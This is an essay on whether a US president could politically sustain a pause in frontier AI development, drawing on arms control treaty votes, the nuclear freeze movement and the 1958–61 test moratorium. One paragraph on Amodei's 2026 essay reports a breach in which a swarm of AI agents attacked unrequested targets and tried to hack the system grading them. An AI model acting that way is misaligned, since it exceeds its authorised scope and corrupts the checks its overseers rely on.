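Party rivalry makes a pause more politically damaging for a president. A senator who gains politically from the president's defeat behaves just like a more hawkish senator with no such motive, so colleagues and historians can't easily tell partisanship from principle. Kreps and colleagues expect that as the parties move apart, more Democratic presidents will face the credibility gap, and more will look for agreements that don't need a treaty vote. Avoiding that vote would help with a pair of matching moratoria on AI, but Congress might still have to pass laws to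 put them into effect, as with many international agreements.

### Treaties since 1945

Kreps and colleagues tested the idea on the major arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Grouped by the party of the president who signed them, the Senate votes were as follows:

| Treaty | Signed | President | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Democratic presidents* | | | |
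| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Kennedy | 80–19 |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Johnson | 88–0 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Johnson | 83–15 |
| SALT II | 1979 | Carter | Withdrawn |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | Clinton | 48–51 (rejected) |
| New START | 2010 | Obama | 71–26 |
| *Republican presidents* | | | |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Nixon | 88–2 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Nixon | 88–2 |
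| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | Nixon | 98–0 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1976 | Ford | 98–0 |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Reagan | 93–5 |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | 1990 | George H. W. Bush | 90–4 |
| START I | 1991 | George H. W. Bush | 93–6 |
| START II | 1993 | George H. W. Bush | 87–4 |
| SORT | 2002 | George W. Bush | 94–0 |

The Senate approved all nine of the Republican presidents' agreements, none with more than six votes against, and four of the Democrats' six. Kreps and colleagues say the difference in approval rates isn't statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 15 agreements. The Senate approved two of the agreements after the presidency had changed parties, Johnson's Non-Proliferation Treaty under Nixon and START II under Bill Clinton.

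About four in five Republican senators who voted supported Democratic presidents' arms control treaties of 1963 and 1968, but only 7 percent supported Clinton's test ban and 32 percent New START. Democrats have continued to back Republican presidents' treaties almost unanimously. A hawkish president who wants arms control can usually count on the doves, who would rather have a modest treaty than none, and so needs to persuade only some of the hawks.

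The vote counts don't show what each president conceded, so Kreps and colleagues looked closely at two pairs of agreements, including SALT I and SALT II, the Cold War limits on long-range nuclear weapons. Nixon made concessions to the military over SALT I, but Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway." The concessions a hawkish leader makes may therefore be policies the leader already wants.

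The other pair came after the Cold War. SORT, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, committed the United States and Russia to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within a decade. George W. Bush's officials negotiated it in five months. The treaty relied on START I's inspection system instead of creating a new one, and Senator John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered." The Senate rejected his proposal to strengthen verification by 50–45. It then approved the treaty with no votes against, and Bush made no major concession to win that approval. (Kreps and colleagues give the tally as 94–0 in their table and 95–0 in their account of the vote.)

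New START, the treaty that Barack Obama signed in 2010, capped warheads at 1,550, below SORT's limit. But it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so by some estimates it made smaller cuts than SORT. It also had a newly negotiated inspection system. The Obama administration had seen SORT pass and expected an easy vote.

Obama faced almost exactly the credibility gap that the model describes. He needed the votes of at least nine Republican senators, and many of them doubted his judgment. Michael McFaul, who worked on the National Security Council at the time, told Kreps that Bush could have asked legislators to trust him, but that they did not trust Obama to have gotten the best deal he could. Senator Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, argued that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons would be bad at negotiating over them.

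The administration sought the endorsement of Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Senate Republican and a longtime opponent of arms control treaties. Officials contacted him at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. When Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernize the nuclear arsenal, more than he said he would have preferred. After Republicans made large gains in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion over ten years.

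Kyl withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept the offer open and won the endorsement of another senator to the right of the pivotal one, Tennessee Republican Bob Corker. Secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents endorsed the treaty in a newspaper article, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it publicly. The treaty passed 71–26, six more votes than it needed.

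This supports the idea of a premium, but dovishness probably wasn't the only reason for it. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, which gave senators new reasons to doubt it. The START I inspections had also expired, and the parties were further apart than in Bush's time. A Republican president who proposed New START in 2010 might have had to make concessions too. It is also unclear how much of the $85 billion was an extra cost, since Obama accepted that the arsenal needed some modernization.

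### How voters treat a hawk's gesture

Kreps and colleagues leave voters out of their model because few people follow the details of arms control. In a Pew survey in December 2010, shortly before the vote on New START, most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. A president who stopped OpenAI and Google DeepMind from training new models couldn't count on the same inattention.

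Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, used survey experiments to test whether the public gives hawks more room to make peace. Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe one they ran in April and May 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. Everyone read about an imaginary President Richards, who was in office in 2027 during a tense standoff with China over the Arctic. The researchers varied his party and whether he was described as a hawk or a dove. In half the versions he pulled troops out of the Arctic and canceled military exercises there, and in the other half he changed nothing.

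Compared with doing nothing, the gesture raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12, a difference of 23 points. Respondents were more confident that the gesture served the national interest when a hawk made it, and they were more likely to see a hawk who made it as a moderate.

Mattes and Weeks then told respondents how China had reacted and asked again. When China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, and the dove lost significantly more. When China responded with friendship, the hawk gained support, but the dove still did worse than if he had done nothing.

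In that last result, respondents marked the dove down even though they knew the gesture had worked. The earlier argument about blame, that voters can't see a disaster a pause prevented, doesn't explain this. A dovish president who ordered a pause might therefore get little credit even if voters could see that the decision was right.

Richards, however, made no attempt to win over opponents. No respected hawk vouched for him, and he offered the military nothing in return. He also had no agreement from China, which makes his gesture more like a unilateral pause than a treaty. The experiment shows how large a dove's problem with the public may be before any bargaining starts. An endorsement that persuades senators might also persuade voters.

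It is not always obvious who counts as a hawk, either. Mattes and Weeks thought Trump's threats against North Korea would help him sell talks with Kim Jong Un to Americans in 2018. According to an editors' note on their article, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz were skeptical that he had a hawk's advantage.

### Why the advantage depends on elections

Hawks can make peace with much less political damage than doves, but they seldom want to. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) describes a trade-off between credibility and motivation. Voters believe a hawk who says that cooperation is wise, because hawks are reluctant to cooperate, and they doubt a dove who says the same, because doves are eager to.

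Hawkish leaders tend to want cooperation less than dovish ones do, but elections give them more reason to risk it. Goldfien cites Kenneth Schultz's argument in *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005) that a hawkish party moves toward the political center when it pursues diplomacy and may pick up voters there. A dovish party that pursues diplomacy moves no closer to the center and confirms its critics' suspicions, so it may have more to gain from looking tough.

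Goldfien argues that this advantage exists only where voters can remove the leader. A dictator doesn't need the public to believe that a deal is wise, so a dovish dictator can pursue one. Some dictators answer to generals or party bosses, but those people usually know a lot about foreign affairs and don't need to judge a deal by the leader's reputation. He concludes that rivals are most likely to make peace when a hawk leads the democracy and a dove leads the dictatorship.

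His main case is the end of the Cold War. Ronald Reagan entered politics as an anti-communist and attacked his own party's president, Gerald Ford, for accommodating Moscow too much. Jimmy Carter came to fear that negotiating with the Soviets would make him look soft on communism. When Reagan negotiated, public approval of his Soviet policy rose sharply. He and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and the Senate approved it 93–5.

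Gorbachev was a dove who never faced Soviet voters in a competitive election for his post, and he felt little need to explain his foreign policy to the public. He replaced his veteran foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, with Eduard Shevardnadze, who was more open to cooperation. He also understood why Reagan's reputation was useful. In July 1986 Nixon urged Gorbachev to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a more dovish president. Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people."

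Goldfien finds the same pattern in the peace between Egypt and Israel. Menachem Begin, a hawk, could persuade Israelis to give up the Sinai Peninsula, and Anwar Sadat could carry on after his foreign ministers resigned in protest. But both cases are successes, and Goldfien chose them partly because each paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove, so they can show how such a pairing works but not how often it does. Neither autocrat was safe, even without voters to fear. Egyptian Islamists who opposed the peace killed Sadat in 1981, and Soviet hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991, though mainly to stop him from loosening Moscow's control over the Soviet republics.

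A hawk's reputation can also be a handicap abroad. Mattes and Weeks (2022) argue in *Reacting to the Olive Branch* that hawks who make conciliatory gestures may face problems with foreign audiences that could offset their advantage at home. An American hawk who proposed a reciprocal AI pause might have the easiest time with the Senate but more trouble convincing Beijing that the offer was sincere. Goldfien suggests that a dovish leader in Beijing could matter as much as a hawkish one in the West, but an American president cannot choose China's leader.

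### What is left to pay with in an AI pause

Arms treaties cover only some weapons, so a president can win hawks' support for a treaty by funding weapons it doesn't cover. New START limited deployed warheads but left Obama free to spend $85 billion on modernizing the arsenal. An AGI pause that stopped every large training run would leave no comparable part of the technology unrestricted. If the president offered hawks a secret military project to build more advanced models, that project would defeat the pause.

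A president could still offer hawks submarines, missile defenses or money to protect computer networks. In the formula, military effort is a single quantity, so a country can make up for a cut in one area by spending more in another. A hawk who sees AI as one military technology among many might accept that trade if the offer were large enough. But if AGI would let a country defeat every other weapon, as some hawks expect, a larger fleet would not make up for letting a rival build it first.

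The president might also offer something closer to AI, such as new data centers and chip factories, or faster military use of existing models. These would appeal to someone worried about falling behind, but they would also let the United States resume training very quickly, and Chinese officials would notice. Kreps and colleagues treat the rival's concession as fixed, so in their model the president's promises at home never cause the rival to back out. They report that Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the defense spending that Carter and Obama offered, but those increases left the treaties' limits intact. China would have more reason to object if the side payment made it easier for the United States to break the pause.

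A narrower pause would be politically easier. If it covered only the largest training runs, the president could still give hawks generous funding for smaller military models. But as those models became more useful, the pause would restrain less, and it might eventually fail to prevent the danger that justified it.

A president ordering an AI pause would also have more people to win over with concessions than one negotiating arms control. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups are active in arms control, and that those groups tend to be ideological. On subjects such as trade, businesses with money at stake lobby Congress and supply it with information, so more people want concessions and the president has less of an information advantage. An AI pause would be more like trade. Companies would know more about their own models than almost any official, and a president who called a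 model dangerous could expect its developer to send engineers to Congress to disagree.

In the model, the endorser assures colleagues that the rival will keep its side of the bargain. A unilateral pause involves no bargain, so the endorser would instead have to say that a system is dangerous enough to stop building even while China carries on. A senator who has spent decades on missile defense has no special authority on that question, and many of the engineers who have it work for the companies the president would be ordering to pause.

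## The case that voters would back a pause

In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking Washington to prepare for a slowdown. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter calls for an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Dario Amodei and two of his Anthropic co-founders signed it. If a developer sent engineers to Congress to object to a pause, the president might now find other engineers to defend it.

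The letter lends some support to the view that voters would back a pause. People who hold this view think that accusing a leader of losing a race persuades officials more than voters, and that refusing to slow down can also hurt a leader politically. They can accept that voters blame leaders for visible losses, because they expect many of those losses to come from AI itself, as it takes jobs or breaks into computers.

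### Who wants a slowdown, and how much of one

The employees asked for tools to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary, not for an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Reece (2026) quotes their statement that society "may need the option to buy time." *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports the signatories' view that no company can risk slowing down alone. OpenAI helped shape the wording, and its Sam Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI with White House officials. A president could quote these statements to defend a pause, though the signatories could reply that they had wanted an international arrangement.

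Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower progress now. He argued that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and that it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

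Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every leading company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and then seeking coordination with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the companies would need an antitrust waiver, and that the stage involving China has four levels, the last being a full pause.

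These arguments are about danger and don't establish how voters would react. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes Amodei's condition that no slowdown may let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," but he also proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A government that enforced such limits would be deliberately slowing development, so it would face many of the same political risks as one that explicitly ordered a pause.

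Campaign groups want much more. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* advertised a "Freeze AI Now" walkout on October 20, 2026, with partners that included National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. In The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026), longtime activists call for a moratorium on new computing capacity for training the largest models until the government has enforceable standards. They point out that data centers need land, permits, water and electricity, which gives the public a way to restrain companies it could not otherwise reach.

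*The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) makes the most direct claim about elections, that voters want a pause on AI itself. David Krueger founded Evitable, one of the walkout's partners, so he has a stake in reading the results this way. Landes traced the votes against data centers mainly to local complaints, and people with those complaints may not mind if a company trains the same model in another state.

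### Why the race charge may work better in Washington

Officials repeat the charge. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the Center for American Progress reported. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, partly to win military partnerships and lighter regulation. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* argues that executives and White House officials use the threat from China to justify a technology that most Americans distrust.

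Officials may be more receptive to this charge than voters are. A senator on a defense committee hears about China constantly from generals, lobbyists and colleagues, while most voters are more likely to encounter AI at work or in a local fight over a data center. But these articles mainly document who makes the charge, so they can't show that voters ignore it.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. If that is right, the United States would lose less of its lead in a pause than hawks expect. Supporters of a pause would still have a harder time explaining this in a campaign than opponents would have pointing to a new Chinese model.

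The other half of the optimistic case is that refusing to act is also politically risky. A president who did nothing about AI in 2020 made no visible decision. Once more than a thousand employees have signed a warning and members of Congress have introduced bills, opponents can say when the president was warned. After a disaster, they could blame the president for choosing not to act, not just for inattention.

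In the earlier worked example, a pause left the leader better off only if the chance of catastrophe was above 22 percent. That threshold would fall to 14 percent if refusing to pause brought the leader 8 units of immediate blame.

A president who can't run again might care more about legacy than votes. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that Trump and Xi limit how many gigawatts of data centers each country may add, and suggests that such a deal could reshape Trump's legacy as visiting China reshaped Nixon's. That would help explain why a president might order a pause, but it would not give other Republicans a reason to defend one.

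### What the nuclear freeze campaign won

Campaigners who want to stop AI often cite the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s as evidence that the public will support restraint in an arms race. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race." She wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that delivered them. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* explains that she thought earlier campaigns had put people off with technical arguments about single weapons and with demands that the United States act alone. A freeze on both sides was simple and would preserve the existing balance.

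In November 1980 activists put a nuclear weapons freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59 percent of the vote in districts that Reagan carried that day. In June 1982 about a million people attended a freeze rally in New York, then the largest protest in American history. The movement's supporters included Catholic bishops, labor unions, retired admirals and people who wanted a balanced budget.

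Ten states voted on nuclear freeze measures in 1982, Wisconsin in September and nine others in November, and only Arizona rejected the freeze. Including city and county votes, roughly a third of the American electorate could vote on one. About three quarters of Wisconsin's voters voted yes, but in California, where the Reagan administration campaigned hard against the measure, it won only about 52 percent. All of the measures were advisory, so voters could support a freeze without giving anything up, and no governor or president had to carry it out.

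Congress was more cautious. In August 1982 the House rejected a freeze by two votes and passed an alternative that Reagan preferred. In May 1983, after Democrats had gained 26 seats in the midterm elections, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The resolution urged the president to negotiate a freeze but could not force him to, and under a House amendment the freeze would lapse if arms reductions did not follow. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. Dozens of members who had voted for the freeze also voted for the MX money. The Senate set the freeze aside in October by 58 to 40, so it never became law.

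Hawks consistently despised the idea of a nuclear freeze. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called it "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity." Yet polls found that at least 70 percent of Americans supported a freeze by both sides, even though Reagan had won the presidency partly by warning that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. This is the best evidence from the history of the freeze that the public can support restraint even when opponents call it weak.

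### Whether the freeze moved Reagan

Reagan's advisers took the nuclear freeze movement seriously. His communications director described a widespread view inside the administration that the freeze was "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense policies," and his national security adviser wrote that the activists should not find out how much attention they were getting. In April 1982 Reagan told radio listeners that nobody could win a nuclear war and that he was with the protesters. The following month he proposed talks on cutting long-range missiles. He also claimed that the Soviets were behind the movement, but the FBI and CIA found no evidence of this.

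Scholars disagree about how much credit the freeze movement deserves for Reagan's later diplomacy. Henry Maar concludes in *Freeze!* that public demand and antinuclear activism made the peace of the late 1980s possible. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) emphasizes Reagan's own growing fear of an accidental war in late 1983, when a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow. Paul Lettow argues in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) that Reagan had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons long before the movement existed. Gorbachev came to power only in 1985, and the campaign had faded by the time the INF Treaty was signed in 1987.

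Reagan's private fears and the freeze movement's influence are hard to separate. In October 1983 he saw an early copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed." The Nation reports that a freeze activist ran the film's very successful publicity campaign without the network's knowledge. But Reagan saw the film before it aired, so the publicity can't account for his reaction.

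The nuclear freeze movement's influence is clearest in Reagan's language and in the pressure on him to start talks. The evidence that it produced the arms control treaties is weaker, and it did not stop his military buildup. Reagan made refusing a freeze less politically damaging by offering speeches and negotiations instead, and his record as a hawk probably made those offers more believable to conservatives. A president who wanted to avoid an AI pause could do something similar with voluntary accords and talks with China. These might satisfy voters if they mainly wanted to know that somebody was dealing with the danger.

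### What the 1984 election showed

Every major Democratic candidate for president in 1984, including the nominee, Walter Mondale, endorsed a nuclear freeze. Reagan opposed it and won 49 states and 59 percent of the vote. At the very least, public support for the freeze didn't give Mondale much protection.

The election result reflected more than voters' views on arms control. The economy was growing quickly, Mondale had promised to raise taxes, and Reagan had spent much of the year presenting himself as a man of peace. Voters could also want a freeze and still prefer Reagan on defense. In a *New York Times* and CBS News poll in May 1982, 72 percent supported a freeze, but most respondents opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger. They wanted both countries to stop at equal strength and did not necessarily want a bigger military. By late that year, Gallup found more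 people saying that the country spent too much on defense than too little.

American companies lead in AI, and a pause would tend to narrow that lead if China kept working, so people who backed a nuclear freeze because it preserved the balance might not back an AI pause. But in 1984 the pollsters Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble reported that a majority of Americans would accept a six-month unilateral freeze to see whether Moscow would follow. Some voters may therefore tolerate the risk of falling behind if the risk is small and the pause has an end date.

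### Why a majority may not protect a president

Polls give every respondent's view equal weight, but people who care strongly about an issue are more likely to change their vote over it. Suppose that 70 of every 100 voters support a pause and 30 oppose it. If the pause leads 1 in 20 supporters to switch their vote to the president and 1 in 5 opponents to switch away, the president gains 3.5 votes and loses 6. These numbers and the variations in the table are invented.

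| Situation | Votes gained | Votes lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 support a pause and 30 oppose it | 3.5 | 6 | −2.5 |
| An accident doubles the share of supporters who switch | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Attacks turn 15 supporters into opponents | 2.75 | 9 | −6.25 |

A president whose pause has 70 percent support in the polls can gain or lose votes, depending on how much those supporters care about it. Political scientists call an issue's prominence in voters' minds its salience, and it can rise quickly. In December 1983, days after *The Day After* aired, 24 percent of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was the country's most important problem, almost four times as many as in July. The presidential election came eleven months later, and a president can't schedule an AI pause so that public alarm peaks on election day.

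A small group that cares intensely about an issue can defeat a larger group that doesn't. In 2013 Colorado required background checks on nearly all gun sales, which polls showed was overwhelmingly popular. It also limited the size of ammunition magazines, which was more contentious. That September voters recalled two state senators who had supported the laws. Turnout was low, and gun owners had a stronger reason to vote than people who vaguely approved of the checks. The intense opponents of an AI pause might include investors, technology workers and people who expected a data center to bring jobs to their town. Nurses, artists and parents who feared AI could support a pause just as intensely, if campaigners could organize them.

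Support can also be shallow, because someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down may never have considered the drawbacks. In September 1993, Gallup found that 59 percent of Americans favored President Bill Clinton's health plan. Insurers and Republicans then attacked it for months as expensive and intrusive, and by the next summer only about 40 percent favored it. A pause would face similar attacks, and some of its drawbacks, such as a falling stock market, would be easy to see.

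Critics could also attack the people behind a pause, as Sacks did with Amodei. Even some supporters of regulation are suspicious of them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. The employees' signatures might therefore help with senators but make some voters suspicious, unless the president could show that the order bound the leading companies too.

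A president's support for an idea can also change who supports it. Randy Kehler, who had helped put the freeze on the Massachusetts ballot, came to regret allying with politicians who had endorsed it mainly to oppose Reagan, because a bipartisan cause became a Democratic one. The October walkout had a narrow base from the start, since most of its partners were progressive groups. A separate open letter against building superintelligence drew broader support. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures, and the signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It is unclear whether such people would keep supporting the demand if a president of the other party turned it into an order.

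### Where the three views disagree

Most of this history can be accepted by pessimists, by those who think a leader can sustain restraint by making concessions on other issues, and by those who expect the public to support a pause. They disagree about what would happen after hawks attacked a pause. If such attacks usually end restraint, concessions only delay defeat. If Kreps and colleagues are right, a president can keep the policy by conceding enough on other issues. A failed agreement is hard to interpret, because it might have failed whatever the president offered, or only because the president offered too little and did so too late.

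Presidents have stopped weapons programs and stayed popular, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much anyone wanted the weapons. If generals found a weapon useless and no company sold it, halting it would be weak evidence of how voters would react to a pause in a technology from which investors expect enormous profits. The precedents are more useful if the leader gave up something valuable and a rival might have gained by continuing.

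Pessimists are right only if accusing a president of letting China get ahead would sway voters, or at least the politicians and donors the president depends on. Krueger's reading of the midterms holds only if voters care more about AI than about the race with China. A president who hoped to win support for a pause might be able to manage the accusation even if it swayed the public, provided that trusted hawks told people the pause was safe. General polls about AI can't settle these questions, which would take evidence of what people choose after hearing about both the danger of continuing and the danger of falling behind.

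The last disagreement is about whether public support would last. Fear after an accident might keep voters behind a president for the first weeks, but a pause in AGI development would probably have to last for years, through at least one election and perhaps a change of president. Those who expect public support must explain why it would outlast the fear that produced it, while pessimists must explain why people would not get used to a pause, as they have to many restrictions that once seemed intolerable.

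## Nuclear test pauses under Eisenhower and Kennedy, 1958 to 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, and none of them resumed until September 1961. During that time, the United States held a midterm and a presidential election, and John F. Kennedy succeeded Dwight Eisenhower. The pause lasted nearly three years despite continual attacks from some of the best-known American weapons scientists.

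### A harm that people could see

A nuclear test in the open air throws up radioactive dust, which later comes down as fallout. In early 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. The testers expected about 8 megatons and got 15, a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of them. Burr and Montford (2003) count 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958 in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*.

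Parents worried most about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium. It passes from grass to cows, then through milk into children's bones. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built and tested American weapons, denied that the tests damaged anyone's health, although its own studies raised doubts about strontium-90 in food. Scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth in 1958 and found rising levels of strontium-90 in them. A government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

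Voters can't see what a pause prevents, but this was largely not a problem with nuclear testing, because fallout was already causing harm that scientists could measure and that would shrink if the tests stopped. A president who paused AI to prevent a catastrophe that had not yet begun would have no comparable evidence to show voters.

Calling for an end to nuclear tests was politically risky for a dove. In the 1956 election the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests. Vice President Richard Nixon called this "catastrophic nonsense," and the Soviet premier's praise for the proposal embarrassed Stevenson. Eisenhower won 41 of the 48 states. In the spring of 1957, Gallup found that nearly two thirds of Americans supported stopping tests if every other country did too, but a year later most opposed stopping alone.

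### Why Eisenhower stopped the tests

Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in western Europe, and few people thought him soft. He had been interested in a test moratorium since at least May 1954, when he complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials told him that the United States had to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them.

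The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 helped change the advice Eisenhower was getting. Many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind in science, and Eisenhower responded by bringing more scientists into the White House, some of whom favored a test ban. In March 1958 a group under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon by the end of the year. If both countries then stopped testing, the United States would keep its lead.

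At the end of March, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping nuclear tests, having just finished a series of them. The announcement put Washington under great political pressure abroad. Over the summer, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 monitoring stations could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. On August 22, the day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Negotiations on a permanent ban would begin on October 31. All three countries hurried through a last round of tests in September and October.

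The Soviet Union then set off two more bombs in early November. Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its promise, but he kept to the pause. A small breach by the rival therefore did not have to end the pause, at least when a president with his military reputation chose to continue it.

In December 1959 the Defense Department pressed for new tests, and Eisenhower announced that the formal moratorium would expire at the end of the month. The United States would then be free to test but would hold off while negotiations continued. Burr and Montford describe a meeting that month at which Nixon concluded that Eisenhower could hardly announce new tests between a goodwill tour and a planned summit and trip to Russia. By then, ending the pause would also have hurt Eisenhower politically, though mostly with foreign governments and publics.

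### The campaign by Teller and Strauss

Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California. He and Strauss had been fighting a test ban since before the pause began. Teller played down the danger of fallout, comparing it to being an ounce overweight. In June 1957 Strauss took him and Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel Prize winner, to tell Eisenhower that a few more years of tests could produce "clean" bombs with almost no fallout. But early tests of these bombs produced much more fallout than the Hiroshima bomb had.

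Teller also warned that a pause would stop the United States from developing small weapons for the battlefield and for defense against aircraft and missiles. Bethe replied that these could be improved but were not critically important, because the country already had weapons of "every type in every yield."

The argument about cheating did more damage. Seismographs record both earthquakes and underground explosions, and small ones are hard to tell apart. Teller and others said that a cheat could make this harder by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern, where the air would absorb part of the shock. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that in theory this could weaken the signal by a factor of 200, so that a 100-kiloton test would look like a half-kiloton one. Another scientist had just estimated that even a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic meters. John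 McCloy, a prominent outside adviser, thought the difficulty of digging one "almost insurmountable."

New American data also seemed to show that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic. Air Force analysts reported that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes than anyone had thought, and any of them might hide a test. The Soviet delegates protested, correctly, that the figures were wrong. The work was so secret that American scientists took several years to find the mistake. Meanwhile, Eisenhower had concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests," and the United States had asked for more inspections than the Soviet Union would accept.

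Strauss went to see Eisenhower two days before the August 1958 announcement. He regarded the decision as a triumph for the Russians and for the Democratic Party. Eisenhower answered that the AEC's alternative "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future." Strauss and Teller lost that argument and failed to get the tests restarted while Eisenhower was president, but they had much more success in making a permanent ban harder to reach. Eisenhower's advisers came to accept an imperfect inspection system that would make cheating risky, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted one that would catch every violation.

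By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty. It would ban all tests except small underground ones, which the countries would pause while they studied how to detect them. On May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit that might have settled the remaining disputes collapsed.

### The missile gap

Eisenhower's critics attacked him more effectively for falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles than over nuclear tests. The rocket that launched Sputnik could also carry a warhead to the United States. A secret American estimate in late 1957 was that the Soviets could have as many as 500 long-range missiles by the early 1960s, and the public soon heard about a "missile gap" through leaks and speeches. Kennedy, then a Massachusetts senator, began using the charge in 1958 and repeated it when he ran for president against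 Nixon in 1960.

Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because of photographs from U-2 flights. But the flights were secret until the Soviets shot one down, and the photographs covered only part of the country, so they could not settle the matter. In February 1961, weeks after Kennedy took office, his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he had found no gap in the Soviets' favor. By that September, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The Soviets seem to have had four launchers for their first long-range missile, far fewer than the United States had.

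A false accusation of falling behind can therefore last through an election if the evidence against it is secret or incomplete. A president who knew from intelligence reports that a rival was also struggling with AI might have the same difficulty rebutting such an accusation. It is impossible to say whether the missile gap claim won Kennedy the election, because he won by fewer than 120,000 votes out of about 68 million and many things could have made the difference.

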